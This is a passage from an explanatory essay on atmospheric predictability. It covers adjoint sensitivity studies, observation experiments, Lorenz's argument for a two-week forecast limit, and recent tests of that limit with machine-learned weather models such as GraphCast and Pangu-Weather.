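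$$\nabla_{x_0} J = M_1^{T} M_2^{T} \cdots M_N^{T}\, \nabla_{x_N} J.$$

The left-hand side is the *adjoint sensitivity*, the gradient of *J* with respect to every initial value. The superscript *T* means that rows and columns swap, which reverses the direction of the calculation. The matrices describe only small differences. Errico warns that the result becomes less reliable for larger changes, and for processes such as convection that switch on and off.

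Neural networks make the calculation easy, because the software that trains them already computes gradients. In *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) trained a network on past weather and used it to forecast Hurricane Ian from 23 September 2022, when the storm was forming in the Caribbean. They calculated how changes in the initial winds would affect the forecast's error. For forecasts six and eight days ahead, the sensitivity lay mostly over the Caribbean. At ten and twelve days, it had also spread upstream to the Pacific, Asia and Europe, while continuing to increase in the Caribbean.

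Europe is upstream of the Caribbean only the long way around the globe, a distance of about 275° of longitude. An influence would have to travel 23° a day to cover that in twelve days, which is close to the speed of the August 2002 packet. This agreement is some evidence that the map reflects real physics. There was reason to doubt that it did, because an earlier neural model had shown an implausibly wide region of influence and this model has a coarse grid, with points 3° apart.

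Sea surface temperature also mattered, much more than the temperature of land or ice. Forecasts for the band between about 40° and 50° north were most sensitive to it off the eastern coasts of the continents, where warm currents meet colder water. In four-day forecasts, the sensitivity was mostly in or just south of the band, but in eight-day forecasts it was stronger and extended from the Arctic seas to the Gulf of Mexico and the South China Sea.

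### Correcting one region at a time

In a *relaxation experiment*, researchers rerun a past forecast and keep adjusting it in one region towards the weather that occurred there. If the forecast then improves elsewhere, that region was a source of the error. Perkan and colleagues did this separately for the tropics, the lowest layer of the atmosphere and the stratosphere, which begins about 10 kilometres up in the middle latitudes.

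Correcting the tropics barely improved forecasts for the middle latitudes. After eight days the improvement had spread only 10–15° beyond the corrected zone. Forecasts for some places farther away improved by up to 5%, but not by a statistically significant amount. Correcting the lowest layer helped a great deal, especially over the stormy parts of the mid-latitude oceans. Correcting the stratosphere helped less, and only after a delay, and the size of this effect depended strongly on the choice of lower boundary.

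The result for the lowest layer is weaker evidence than it looks. The correction included surface pressure and continued throughout the forecast, so it kept supplying the model with the actual positions of highs and lows. This would be expected to improve the forecast greatly even if the layer's initial state mattered little. The result for the tropics doesn't have this weakness, because even continuously correcting the tropical weather made hardly any difference.

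In Perkan and colleagues' sensitivity maps, mid-latitude forecasts depended somewhat on humidity near the equator. The researchers suggest that this dependence is negligible in practice because the forecasts are much more sensitive to the middle and polar latitudes. Forecasts for the equator, by contrast, were sensitive to the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. Lorenz had wondered in 1972 whether a disturbance could cross the equator at all. For Hurricane Ian, the sensitivity mostly stopped at the equator, at least within twelve days.

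### Removing and adding observations

Meteorologists can also test how much observations influence a forecast by leaving them out. In *EFSO at Different Geographical Locations Verified with Observing System Experiments* (2021), Yamazaki, Miyoshi and colleagues removed the weather-balloon readings of three neighbouring stations from the starting data of a global forecast, and compared the result with a forecast that used all the data. They did this for four locations in the Arctic, four in the middle latitudes and four in the tropics, with 91 forecasts for each.

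For the first three days, the effects of the readings spread in the directions expected from the winds. In the cases that Yamazaki and colleagues mapped in detail, the effect moved east from a mid-latitude location and west with the trade winds from a tropical one. The effects of Arctic readings spread the most widely. All twelve sets of readings improved the forecast at six hours. But from about the fourth day, areas where the forecast was better and areas where it was worse grew side by side in the middle latitudes, regardless of where the missing stations were. Yamazaki and colleagues attribute this to the storm tracks, where chaos amplifies any differences that reach them.

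This is consistent with the relaxation experiments if we distinguish counterfactual dependence (whether changing a region's state would change the outcome) from predictive relevance (whether knowing that state better would improve the forecast). Leaving out data from three tropical balloons changes the mid-latitude forecast within a week, but perfect knowledge of the tropics barely improves that forecast.

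If influence were concentrated in a few sensitive places, it would be worthwhile to send aircraft there before a storm. Meteorologists have tried such *targeted observations* since the 1990s. The early campaigns reduced forecast errors by 10–15% in some cases, but the benefits of later ones were small. One American programme found no overall benefit in 2011, which contributed to its suspension in 2014. Better models and better routine data may partly explain why the benefits shrank.

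In *Can Observation Targeting Be a Wild Goose Chase?*, Lloveras, Doyle and Durran propose another explanation, based on a snowstorm in November 2018. New York City was forecast to get one or two inches of snow and got more than six. Knowing how the weather had turned out, the researchers used an adjoint model to calculate which changes to the starting conditions would have corrected the forecast two days ahead. (Other researchers have calculated such corrections with GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model.) No change exceeded 2.2 degrees in temperature or 1.2 metres per second in wind, and most would have been invisible on an ordinary weather map, but together they covered much of North America.

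Lloveras and colleagues then made two versions of the correction. One kept only the changes inside the most sensitive area, a box 15° on each side, which is a typical size for an aircraft mission. The other kept only the changes outside it. They scaled both to the same total energy, which made the changes inside the box larger than in the original correction, but these still improved the forecast much less than the changes across the rest of the continent. A finer model, with grid points 4 kilometres apart instead of 30, made a different error before the correction, so the correction no longer improved its forecast. Even in that model, the widespread changes altered the storm far more than the concentrated ones. This is one storm, but it suggests that a map of the strongest sensitivities can be a misleading guide to the region of dependence. Two days ahead, that region was already the size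 of a continent, and its less sensitive outer parts together had more effect than its centre.

### Once round the globe

The Earth is round, so this widening has to stop somewhere. Grazzini and Lucarini (2010), in *Climatology of extratropical atmospheric wave packets in the Northern Hemisphere*, tracked wave packets in weather records from 1958 to 2010. In winter, packets made up of the shorter waves moved east at an average of 22° of longitude a day. At 45° north a degree of longitude is about 79 kilometres, so this is 1,730 kilometres a day, or 20 metres per second. A full circle at that latitude is about 28,300 kilometres, and an influence moving at this speed would complete it in

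$$\frac{360^\circ}{22^\circ\ \text{per day}} \approx 16\ \text{days}.$$

A disturbance that spread equally fast to the east and the west would need only eight.

Most packets don't last sixteen days. The winter packets that Grazzini and Lucarini tracked typically survived for about five days, long enough to cover less than a third of the latitude circle. Souders found strong evidence that some packets last more than 30 days and go round the Northern Hemisphere up to twice, but Wirth and colleagues note that estimates of how common long-lived packets are vary widely with the tracking method. An influence can also pass from one packet to another, because a storm it has altered can start a new one. Sixteen days is therefore a rough figure for how long an influence takes to go round if nothing delays it. The traditional estimate is that detailed forecasts fail after two weeks, so they have already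 failed by the time the whole latitude band matters.

Weather supports, with qualifications, the premise that a more distant outcome depends on more of the present. The region that matters grows mainly upstream, and a place inside it may matter a great deal or, like the tropics for a European forecast, hardly at all. After two or three weeks, the region can grow little further except towards the equator and into the other hemisphere.

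The outcome can still come to depend on other kinds of variable. The sea warms and cools much more slowly than the air, so a difference in its temperature can go on affecting the weather long after the starting day's winds are no longer useful for predicting it. Perkan and colleagues' model kept sea ice, snow and soil moisture fixed at their starting values throughout each forecast. They think this probably helps over a week or two but makes the model less suitable for longer ranges, when the ice melts and the soil dries out.

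## Why weather forecasts were thought to fail after about two weeks

The two-week figure comes from a 1966 report by a panel of American meteorologists under Jule Charney, who were studying whether a worldwide system of weather observation was feasible. They needed to know how far ahead good data could support a forecast. Lorenz (1982) later explained that knowing the weather is unstable is not enough to determine this limit. Most estimates have come from running a model of the atmosphere from two similar starting states and measuring how fast the runs diverge.

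Charney's panel relied mainly on a global model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at the University of California, Los Angeles. Errors in this model doubled about every five days. The panel concluded from this that the limit was "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer" (quoted in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, 2024).

Errors grew more slowly in another model, by Joseph Smagorinsky. But its weather was nearly periodic for the first 30 days, and the panel thought this unrealistic, because the real atmosphere always seems to be unstable. Once the model's weather became irregular, errors doubled every six or seven days.

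Errors that double every five days grow about sevenfold in fourteen days, so the panel's estimate implies that a forecast becomes worthless once its initial error has grown that much. In 1969 Lorenz searched weather records for pairs of days with similar weather, tracked how each pair diverged, and estimated that small errors double in less than three days. The records contained no very close pairs, so he had to extrapolate. If errors double every two and a half days, sevenfold growth takes only a week. Better measurements would extend the forecast. With a five-day doubling time, each halving of the initial error adds five days, and under this argument forecasters could keep halving it indefinitely. Charney's two weeks is therefore the range for a given quality of measurement, not a finite limit on predictability.

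### Lorenz's argument from small eddies

Also in 1969, Lorenz published a different argument, which implies that the forecast range stays finite however good the measurements become. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains it for general readers. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the cyclone double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Motions of different sizes also affect one another, so an error in an eddy eventually becomes an error in the cyclone.

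If forecasters knew every motion larger than 10 kilometres perfectly but nothing about smaller ones, their forecast would have the wrong small eddies from the start. These would disturb slightly larger eddies, which would disturb larger ones in turn, until the error reached the scale of cyclones. If better instruments missed only motions smaller than 5 kilometres, the error would have to spread through one more range of sizes. But the smallest eddies turn over fastest, so this extra step would take less time than any of the others.

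In Palmer's illustration, a forecast lasts seven days and each halving of the scale adds half as much time as the one before. The range becomes 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds 14. Palmer calls this limit "the real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from ordinary sensitive dependence, in which the gains do not shrink.

### Adding up the turnover times

How quickly the gains shrink depends on how the atmosphere's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Meteorologists describe an eddy's size by its *wavenumber* k, which doubles when the size halves. The *energy spectrum* E(k) gives the energy per unit of wavenumber. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, in which large eddies break up into smaller ones, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3).

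An eddy's *turnover time* τ is the time that air moving at the eddy's typical speed v takes to cross a distance of 1/k. The energy in eddies of roughly that size is k × E(k), so v is proportional to the square root of kE(k), and

$$\tau(k) = \frac{1}{k\,v} \;\propto\; k^{-3/2}\,E(k)^{-1/2} \;\propto\; k^{-3/2}\,k^{5/6} = k^{-2/3}.$$

Halving an eddy's size therefore multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If an error takes about one turnover time to pass from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large, then an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones, with turnover time τ₁, after

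$$T = \tau_1\left(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\tau_1}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau_1.$$

The meteorologist Douglas Lilly derived this version in the early 1970s (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024, *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*). Lorenz had arrived at the factor of 0.63 by looking at his own results. He had divided atmospheric motion into 21 bands, with wavelengths from 40,000 kilometres down to 38 metres, each half the length of the one before. For each band he calculated how long the error would take to become as energetic as the motion itself, making the forecast for that band useless. The times ranged from 2.9 minutes in the smallest band to 16.8 days in the largest.

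The error reached the largest band 6.7 days after it filled the next one down. Multiplying that figure by 0.63 at each step gives the following times.

| Size of the motions in which the error starts | Time gained by the last halving | Time until the error fills the largest band |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 km | – | 6.7 days |
| 10,000 km | 4.2 days | 10.9 days |
| 5,000 km | 2.7 days | 13.6 days |
| 2,500 km | 1.7 days | 15.3 days |
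| 38 m | 1.5 minutes | 18.1 days |

The total differs a little from Lorenz's 16.8 days because his intervals did not shrink as evenly. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than 38 metres would add about a minute and a half.

In real air the series ends, because viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Errors finer than that grow at a steady exponential rate, so each further halving of the error adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast. But eddies of that size turn over in roughly a tenth of a second, so a thousand more halvings would add only a minute or two. Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the mathematical equations of fluid motion have an exact limit on how far ahead they can be predicted.

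### Why the slope of the spectrum matters

If the energy falls off more steeply, as k^(−3), the formula for the turnover time gives k^(−3/2) × k^(3/2), which is constant, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn over. Each halving of the smallest scale observed then adds the same amount of time to the forecast, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no limit. Forecasters could extend their range as far as they liked by observing ever smaller motions.

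The atmosphere's energy spectrum is close to k^(−3) for large weather systems and close to k^(−5/3) from a few hundred kilometres downwards. Lorenz used the k^(−5/3) slope for the large systems too, and *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) describes this as part of the main objection to his model.

A spectrum that is steep at large scales and shallow at small ones still gives a finite limit, because whether the sum converges depends on the small eddies. Suppose the spectrum is steep from 4,000 down to 500 kilometres and shallow below that. Eddies of 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 kilometres contribute one full turnover time each, and everything from 500 kilometres down contributes 2.7 more. The limit is then 5.7 turnover times instead of 2.7. The steep range can also hide the fast growth of small errors. Leung found in *Weather Predictability*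 that it damps this growth until a model's grid is fine enough to resolve a few kilometres.

All of this assumes that errors grow in step with turnover times, which may not be true. Lloveras, Tierney and Durran simulated realistic storms in 2022 and found that the slope of the spectrum had little effect on how predictable the storms' smaller features were.

### Objections to the 1969 model

Shen and colleagues argue that Lorenz's calculation never established a two-week limit for the real atmosphere. The equations for the error are linear, so the model is not chaotic, and Lorenz stopped the growth in each band when the error matched the energy of the motion. The model also lacks friction and *baroclinic instability*, the process by which mid-latitude storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. In one discussion, Lorenz himself put the limit at "perhaps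 three weeks" and added that he could not rigorously defend some of his assumptions. In *The Essence of Chaos*, he credited the two-week figure to Charney's report.

Shen and colleagues also checked the factor of 0.63 against Lorenz's published results. The factor requires an exponent of 2/3, but 9 of the 19 exponents they calculated differ from that value by more than 15%. This weakens the link with turbulence theory but hardly affects the conclusion, since any factor below one gives a finite sum. Their average exponents, 0.74 to 0.82, would make the total about 2.3 to 2.5 times the first term.

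Another objection is that the sum depends on which wavenumbers are included. Lorenz used 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If we include every whole number instead, the turnover times add up to infinity even for the k^(−5/3) spectrum. But an error would then need a full turnover time to get from wavenumber 1,001 to 1,000, even though eddies at those wavenumbers are almost the same size. Doubling the wavenumber each time seems more sensible if errors spread mainly between eddies of clearly different sizes.

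*Recent Advances in Predictability and Prediction* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2024) treats the two-week limit as a hypothesis comparable to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the growth of computing power. On this view, the limit is a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s, not a law of physics. But one reviewer of the 2024 reanalysis pointed out that flaws in Lorenz's model do not make the real limit any longer. Testing whether it is longer requires models with storms, moisture and friction.

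### From thunderclouds to the whole globe

In such models, small errors do spread to large scales, but through particular kinds of weather rather than uniformly from each size of eddy to the next larger one. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), summarise a three-stage account that Fuqing Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2007.

1. **Convection.** A tiny difference in temperature or moisture can decide whether rising air grows into a thundercloud. Once it does, condensing water releases heat, which makes the air rise faster. Within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that started almost identical have completely different clouds.
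2. **Adjustment.** The misplaced heating disturbs the surrounding air, and waves carry the disturbance outwards. The winds then adjust towards *geostrophic balance*, in which the effect of the Earth's rotation offsets the push from high to low pressure, so that air circles round highs and lows. The error now consists of slightly misplaced highs and lows.
3. **Growth to planetary scale.** The misplaced highs and lows diverge further as the weather systems develop. After about two weeks, even the planet-sized waves in the two simulations no longer resemble each other.

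The evidence comes largely from *identical-twin experiments*, in which researchers run the same model twice with a minute difference at the start and treat one run as the truth. Falko Judt did this in 2018 with a global model detailed enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly, adding faint noise to one of two 20-day runs. In stormy regions the difference grew by several orders of magnitude within a day. After two or three days it reached the zones where mid-latitude storms form, and then it grew exponentially. According to Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, errors in experiments of this kind level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. (Their own results, with a machine-learned model, challenge the limit.)

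Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, used twin runs of an American model with a 3-kilometre grid and ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose model had a 9-kilometre grid. They estimated that forecasts at the time were useful for about 10 days, and found that reducing the initial error tenfold would add up to five more. The test cases were a cold surge in northern Europe and heavy rains in China, according to Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*, a press release on the study. In it, co-author Kerry Emanuel says Lorenz "proved" that weather can be forecast only so far ahead, which is a stronger claim than any Lorenz made.

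A 2022 study by Selz and colleagues also concluded that mid-latitude forecasts could improve by only four or five days. There would be no such ceiling if errors grew at a steady exponential rate. These experiments support a finite limit of roughly two weeks without relying on Lorenz's equations. However, they measure only the predictability of the models, and even a 3-kilometre grid leaves out the smaller eddies that Lorenz's argument depends on.

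### What limits forecasts now

Present-day forecasts fail before small eddies have had time to matter much. Palmer explains that weather observations are typically tens of kilometres apart, so a forecast starts with the smallest motions almost entirely wrong, and those errors can hardly get any larger. The errors in the large patterns are relatively small and start growing immediately. According to Selz and Craig, the initial errors in forecasts are still large enough that their growth begins in the last of the three stages.

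Lloveras, Durran and Doyle (2023), in *The Two- to Four-Day Predictability of Midlatitude Cyclones*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They simulated an idealised storm on a 4-kilometre grid and disturbed it in two ways, each with the same total energy. One disturbance was a broad pattern about 1,000 kilometres across, chosen with an adjoint model to be especially damaging. The other was a patch of ripples 28 kilometres long, placed where it was raining. Both were about as large as the errors in real starting data.

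| | Broad pattern | Small ripples |
|---|---|---|
| Largest initial temperature change | 1 degree | about 2 degrees |
| Extra depth of the storm's central pressure after two days | more than 8 hPa | 0.85 hPa |
| Position of the storm after two days | several hundred km away | about the same |

The ripples scrambled the rain clouds for the first twelve hours, but the clouds that formed later followed the large-scale winds, which had hardly changed. Even at a tenth of its original strength, the broad pattern changed the storm's intensity more than the full-strength ripples did. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the researchers chose the broad pattern for its effect on the storm's pressure and the ripples only for their location. Still, the ripples were in the rain, where conditions favored their growth.

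Durran and Gingrich (2014) had found much the same with a modified version of Lorenz's 1969 model. When they removed the initial errors at wavelengths below 400 kilometres, the error growth hardly changed after the first few hours. Removing the errors at longer wavelengths slowed the growth greatly.

Lloveras and colleagues also compare the sizes of errors in earlier studies. In the 2007 simulations by Zhang and colleagues, random temperature noise of 0.2 degrees took a day and a half to shift the height of a mid-level pressure surface by about 10 metres. In another study, a difference of about that size over the Rocky Mountains at the start of a forecast was important for correctly predicting the weather over Europe six days later. Small-scale noise therefore takes a day or two to grow as large as the errors that forecasts start with.

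A 2022 study by Selz and colleagues estimated that errors spreading up from small scales will become the main problem only once forecasters have cut the initial errors to about 10% of their present size. Until then, knowing the details of small eddies would do little to improve forecasts, even though next month's weather would be different if those eddies were different. Forecasters would gain more from measuring the large patterns better.

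## Whether machine-learned weather models have overturned the limit

The best evidence for a two-week limit comes from physics-based models. Since about 2022, researchers have also been able to test the limit with neural networks trained on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most of these networks are trained on about forty years of the European reanalysis ERA5. Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses the global weather now and six hours ago to compute the weather six hours ahead, and repeats this step on its own output to make longer forecasts of any length. Such models now rival the best physics-based ones, and in 2026 researchers drew opposite conclusions from them about the limit.

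### Fitting the starting state in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how good a GraphCast forecast could be if someone chose its starting state already knowing the weather that followed. They began with ERA5's state for the start time, ran the forecast, and measured its error *L* against ERA5's record of the following days. They then computed how *L* would respond to a small change in each starting value, and moved every value a little in the direction that lowers it:

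$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the starting state after *i* rounds, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient is the adjoint sensitivity, recomputed after every adjustment. It becomes too erratic to follow for long forecasts, so the starting state was fitted to the first two days of weather, then the first five, then the first eight, and so on, with 25 to 100 rounds at each length. Fitting one starting state took about four hours on a graphics processor.

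They did this for two start times on every day of 2020, 732 in all, fitting 14 days of weather each time. The error at day 10 fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. (This is squared error. The typical error itself fell by a bit more than 60%.)

Beyond 14 days, the adjustments became too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Sensitive dependence causes this, because if errors double every day, fitting another 18 days requires adjustments about 260,000 times finer. Vonich and Hakim therefore repeated 61 of the cases with 64-bit numbers and fitted 32 days, the most their hardware allowed. They scored these forecasts by *anomaly correlation*, which compares the predicted pattern of departures from normal with the actual one. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually count anything above 0.6 as useful. For the large-scale pressure pattern a few kilometres up, the score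 stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33.

The adjustments were about as large as the errors that starting data normally contain. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other studies suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak, so part of the adjustment probably corrects an error in ERA5.

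### What the fitted states can and cannot show

So for each of these dates there is a realistic starting state from which GraphCast follows the actual weather for almost four weeks. But forecasters can't find that state when they make the forecast, because calculating *L* requires weather that hasn't happened yet. They also can't rely on adjustments from past dates. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%. Most of each adjustment is specific to its date, and after a day or two the best adjustment is quite different.

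The doubling map shows that a good starting state can exist without making the outcome predictable. If someone tosses a coin a hundred times and writes the results as digits after a binary point, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the doubling map will reproduce every toss when started from that number. But nobody could have known the number before the coin was tossed.

GraphCast's fit is harder than this, because its two input states contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they have to match. But neighbouring weather values are strongly correlated, so the number of independent values is much smaller. Sensitive dependence also makes the fitting easier, because a tiny adjustment at the start can produce a large change later. The same effect helped Laskar steer the simulated Mercury.

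Vonich and Hakim had a reason to think their result is evidence about the atmosphere. They used a version of GraphCast with grid points about 110 kilometres apart, which leaves out thunderclouds and small eddies. If errors in such small motions ruin the large patterns within two weeks, forecasts from a model without them should no longer resemble the actual weather by then, whatever the starting state. GraphCast's forecasts resembled it for much longer, so Vonich and Hakim suggest that small motions may affect large ones only weakly. The other possibility is that the fitted starting state compensates in advance for errors GraphCast would otherwise make later, including those due to the missing eddies.

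To tell these apart, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, another neural network, from the 732 starting states they had fitted with GraphCast. A more accurate starting state should improve any decent model's forecast, whereas one that compensates for GraphCast's mistakes should help only GraphCast. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, on day 4, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. (In an earlier study of a single heatwave, they had found similar gains in both models and concluded that model error wasn't critical.) The test puts the fitted states at a slight disadvantage, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input states and has no input for vertical motion. Still, much of the improvement seems specific to GraphCast.

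The fit could also resemble an *adversarial example*, a tiny change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely because ten times as many rounds of fitting barely reduced the error further, and because the adjustments form physically sensible patterns such as the stronger Hadley circulation. But that pattern is in the average adjustment, which accounts for very little of the improvement.

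### Looking for the fast early growth

If small errors limit forecasts to two weeks, smaller errors must grow faster than larger ones. Selz and Craig tested whether machine-learned models reproduce this. They ran six such models and ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based model, each from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the normal uncertainty in starting data.

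In the finest version of ICON, with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mainly where it was raining. None of the machine-learned models showed this pattern. Some showed only the slow growth typical of large errors. In others the differences grew quickly at first, but as noise scattered across the map regardless of rain. Selz and Craig attribute the noise mostly to rounding on graphics processors. It disappeared in two of the models when they ran on an ordinary processor.

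They also varied the size of the initial differences from 100% to 0.1% of the normal uncertainty, and measured how long the forecasts took to diverge by a set amount. If there is a finite limit, this time should level off as the differences shrink.

| Model | Early growth of tiny differences | Where the forecast range levels off |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | very fast, in rainy areas | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | slow | nowhere |
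| GraphCast | fast, from numerical noise | 15 days, or 17 on an ordinary processor |
| NeuralGCM | fast, from numerical noise | 17 days, or nowhere on an ordinary processor |
| FourCastNet, GenCast | slightly fast, from numerical noise | unclear |

Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause. The errors in a reanalysis are about a thousand times larger than the initial differences in this test, so a network trained on it can't learn what such small differences lead to. They consider physics-based models more reliable on this question. Their view is reasonable, but all their forecasts start on one June day in 2021, and the 2.5-kilometre version of ICON needed too much computing time to be used in the test of the limit. The estimate of 12–13 days comes from versions with grid spacings of 20 kilometres or more.

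A machine-learned model in which small errors don't grow quickly can't show that they don't grow quickly in the atmosphere. But this objection doesn't settle whether the limit has been overturned, because Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with a record of the actual weather.

In May 2026, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the starting states of several machine-learned weather models and compared the results with undisturbed runs (*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*). In Aurora, a large model from Microsoft, the gap between the two runs first shrank, because the network smoothed the noise away, and then widened as the runs settled into different weather. Aurora even produced realistic weather when they started it from a picture of a cat. GraphCast amplified the noise instead. A network that removes fine detail can't pass errors in that detail on to larger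 scales, but two runs of it can still diverge.

This may also explain a disagreement about Pangu-Weather. Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, calls the missing butterfly effect controversial because Pangu-Weather's forecasts for Typhoon Khanun, which zigzagged across the western Pacific in 2023, can be sensitive to small changes in the starting state. But Selz and Craig found that smaller errors in the model don't grow faster than larger ones. They don't deny that its forecasts diverge, and a sensitive typhoon track isn't evidence that smaller errors grow faster.

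### Whether coarse data explain the skill

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the missing error growth and the accurate forecasts have the same cause. The training data are *coarse-grained*, meaning they leave out small and fast motions. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small ones, so it avoids their fast-growing errors.

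They tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere with eight large, slow variables arranged in a ring. Each is coupled to 32 small variables that change about ten times faster. The large ones obey

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = X_{i-1}\,(X_{i+1} - X_{i-2}) - X_i + 20 - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j}.$$

The first term makes neighbours interact, the second acts as friction, the constant 20 supplies energy, and the sum represents the effect of the small variables. The small variables obey a similar equation. Because the equations are known exactly, Hassanzadeh and colleagues could decide how much of the system each network learned from. They gave some networks all 264 variables and others only the eight large ones, and recorded the data at every step of the simulation, every fifth step or every tenth step. All the networks had the same design.

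Networks trained on the fullest data showed the rapid growth of small errors. Those trained on the coarsest data didn't, but their forecasts of the large variables had only about a seventh as much error. The growth rates measured in the large variables may explain this difference. If one unit of the toy system's time stands for five days, as is usual, these rates convert as follows.

| System | Growth rate per time unit | Lyapunov time |
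|---|---|---|
| The equations themselves | 21.9 | 5.5 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, every step | 26.8 | 4.5 hours |
| Network trained on large variables, every step | 3.1 | 39 hours |
| Network trained on large variables, every tenth step | 2.8 | 43 hours |

Leaving out the small variables made nearly all the difference, while the longer time step added little.

The networks with full data forecast worse partly because of faster error growth, but also because they had more to learn. The one trained on everything made an average error of 0.038 in the large variables at each step. The coarsest made an error of 0.048, but its steps were ten times as long. So, apart from any difference in growth rates, the first network made almost as much error per step and needed ten times as many steps to cover the same period.

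For real weather, Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrinks from 24 hours to one, small differences grow faster and look more like those in ICON, while the range of useful forecasts falls from 9.3 days to 2.0. This fits the explanation, but the one-hour version has to run 48 times to reach two days, and each run adds some error. According to Selz and Craig, Pangu-Weather's versions become less accurate as the step gets shorter, and the designers meant the short-step versions only to fill in the hours between longer steps.

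Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have found the real butterfly effect in the one-hour version. The fastest error growth in that version doesn't particularly coincide with rain, and its forecasts can become unphysical near the poles.

Friction and mixing erase differences, as in Lorenz's cup of coffee. A model running backwards has to recreate those differences, and any small error grows rapidly, so a physics-based simulation run in reverse fails almost at once. Surprisingly, a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained to predict yesterday's weather from today's remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching network that predicts forwards. In the Lorenz 96 model, the ability to predict backwards disappeared when the training data included the small variables at every step. The data that networks normally learn from thus seem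 to describe a smoother system than the real one, with much of the friction and the fast growth of errors missing.

This refines Selz and Craig's suspicion that errors in the reanalyses used for training explain why the networks lack the fast growth of small initial differences. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained other networks on the output of a simple climate model, which has no such errors because that output is exactly what the networks are meant to learn, and the fast growth was still missing.

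In September, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that generate many different forecasts from one starting state. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over five days, as they should. The paper also reports that the models reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. At about 400 kilometres, though, only one model, a version of NeuralGCM, began with differences small enough to have much room to grow, and they didn't grow. In the other three, the differences were already near their maximum at the start, but those models also failed to move energy from small motions to larger ones the way the European Centre's physics-based model does.

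### Adjusting the model instead of the weather

In November, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested their earlier interpretation. This time they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast instead. For each of 36 start dates in 2017, they added a small correction to the network's internal numbers, chosen to best reproduce the following ten days of weather.

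Adjusting the model reduced the error over ten days by 76%, about as much as adjusting the starting state, which reduced it by 79%. Adjusting both reduced it by 80%. A good fit therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

Even a correction to GraphCast that had only 1,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 10.8 million in the starting state, cut the error at day 10 by 71%. Yet the same correction made the forecast slightly worse at six hours, when one would expect a repair to the model's physics to help from the beginning. More likely, the correction nudged the forecast slightly early on, and chaos amplified that nudge into the desired weather by day 10.

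Vonich and Hakim then tried to separate the two kinds of error by using Pangu-Weather as a check during the fitting. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it helped GraphCast alone, they discarded it and adjusted GraphCast's internal numbers instead.

| Reduction in error from the fitted starting state alone | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
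| Without the check | 79% | 14% |
| With the check | 31% | 21% |

With the check, the starting states helped GraphCast much less and Pangu-Weather somewhat more. Adding the correction to GraphCast raised its total improvement back to 75%. But by itself, from the original starting states, the correction improved the forecast by 7% on the first day and worsened it by 9% on the fifth. The 31% and 21% probably better reflect how much of the original gain came from describing the atmosphere more accurately, though they may still be too high, since both networks were trained on ERA5 and may have the same errors.

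In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error by 87%. They write that this much freedom makes *overfitting* more plausible, meaning that the corrections reproduce one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything that applies to others. They cannot say where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins in any of their experiments, and they now consider it uncertain whether the 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

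### What is still in dispute

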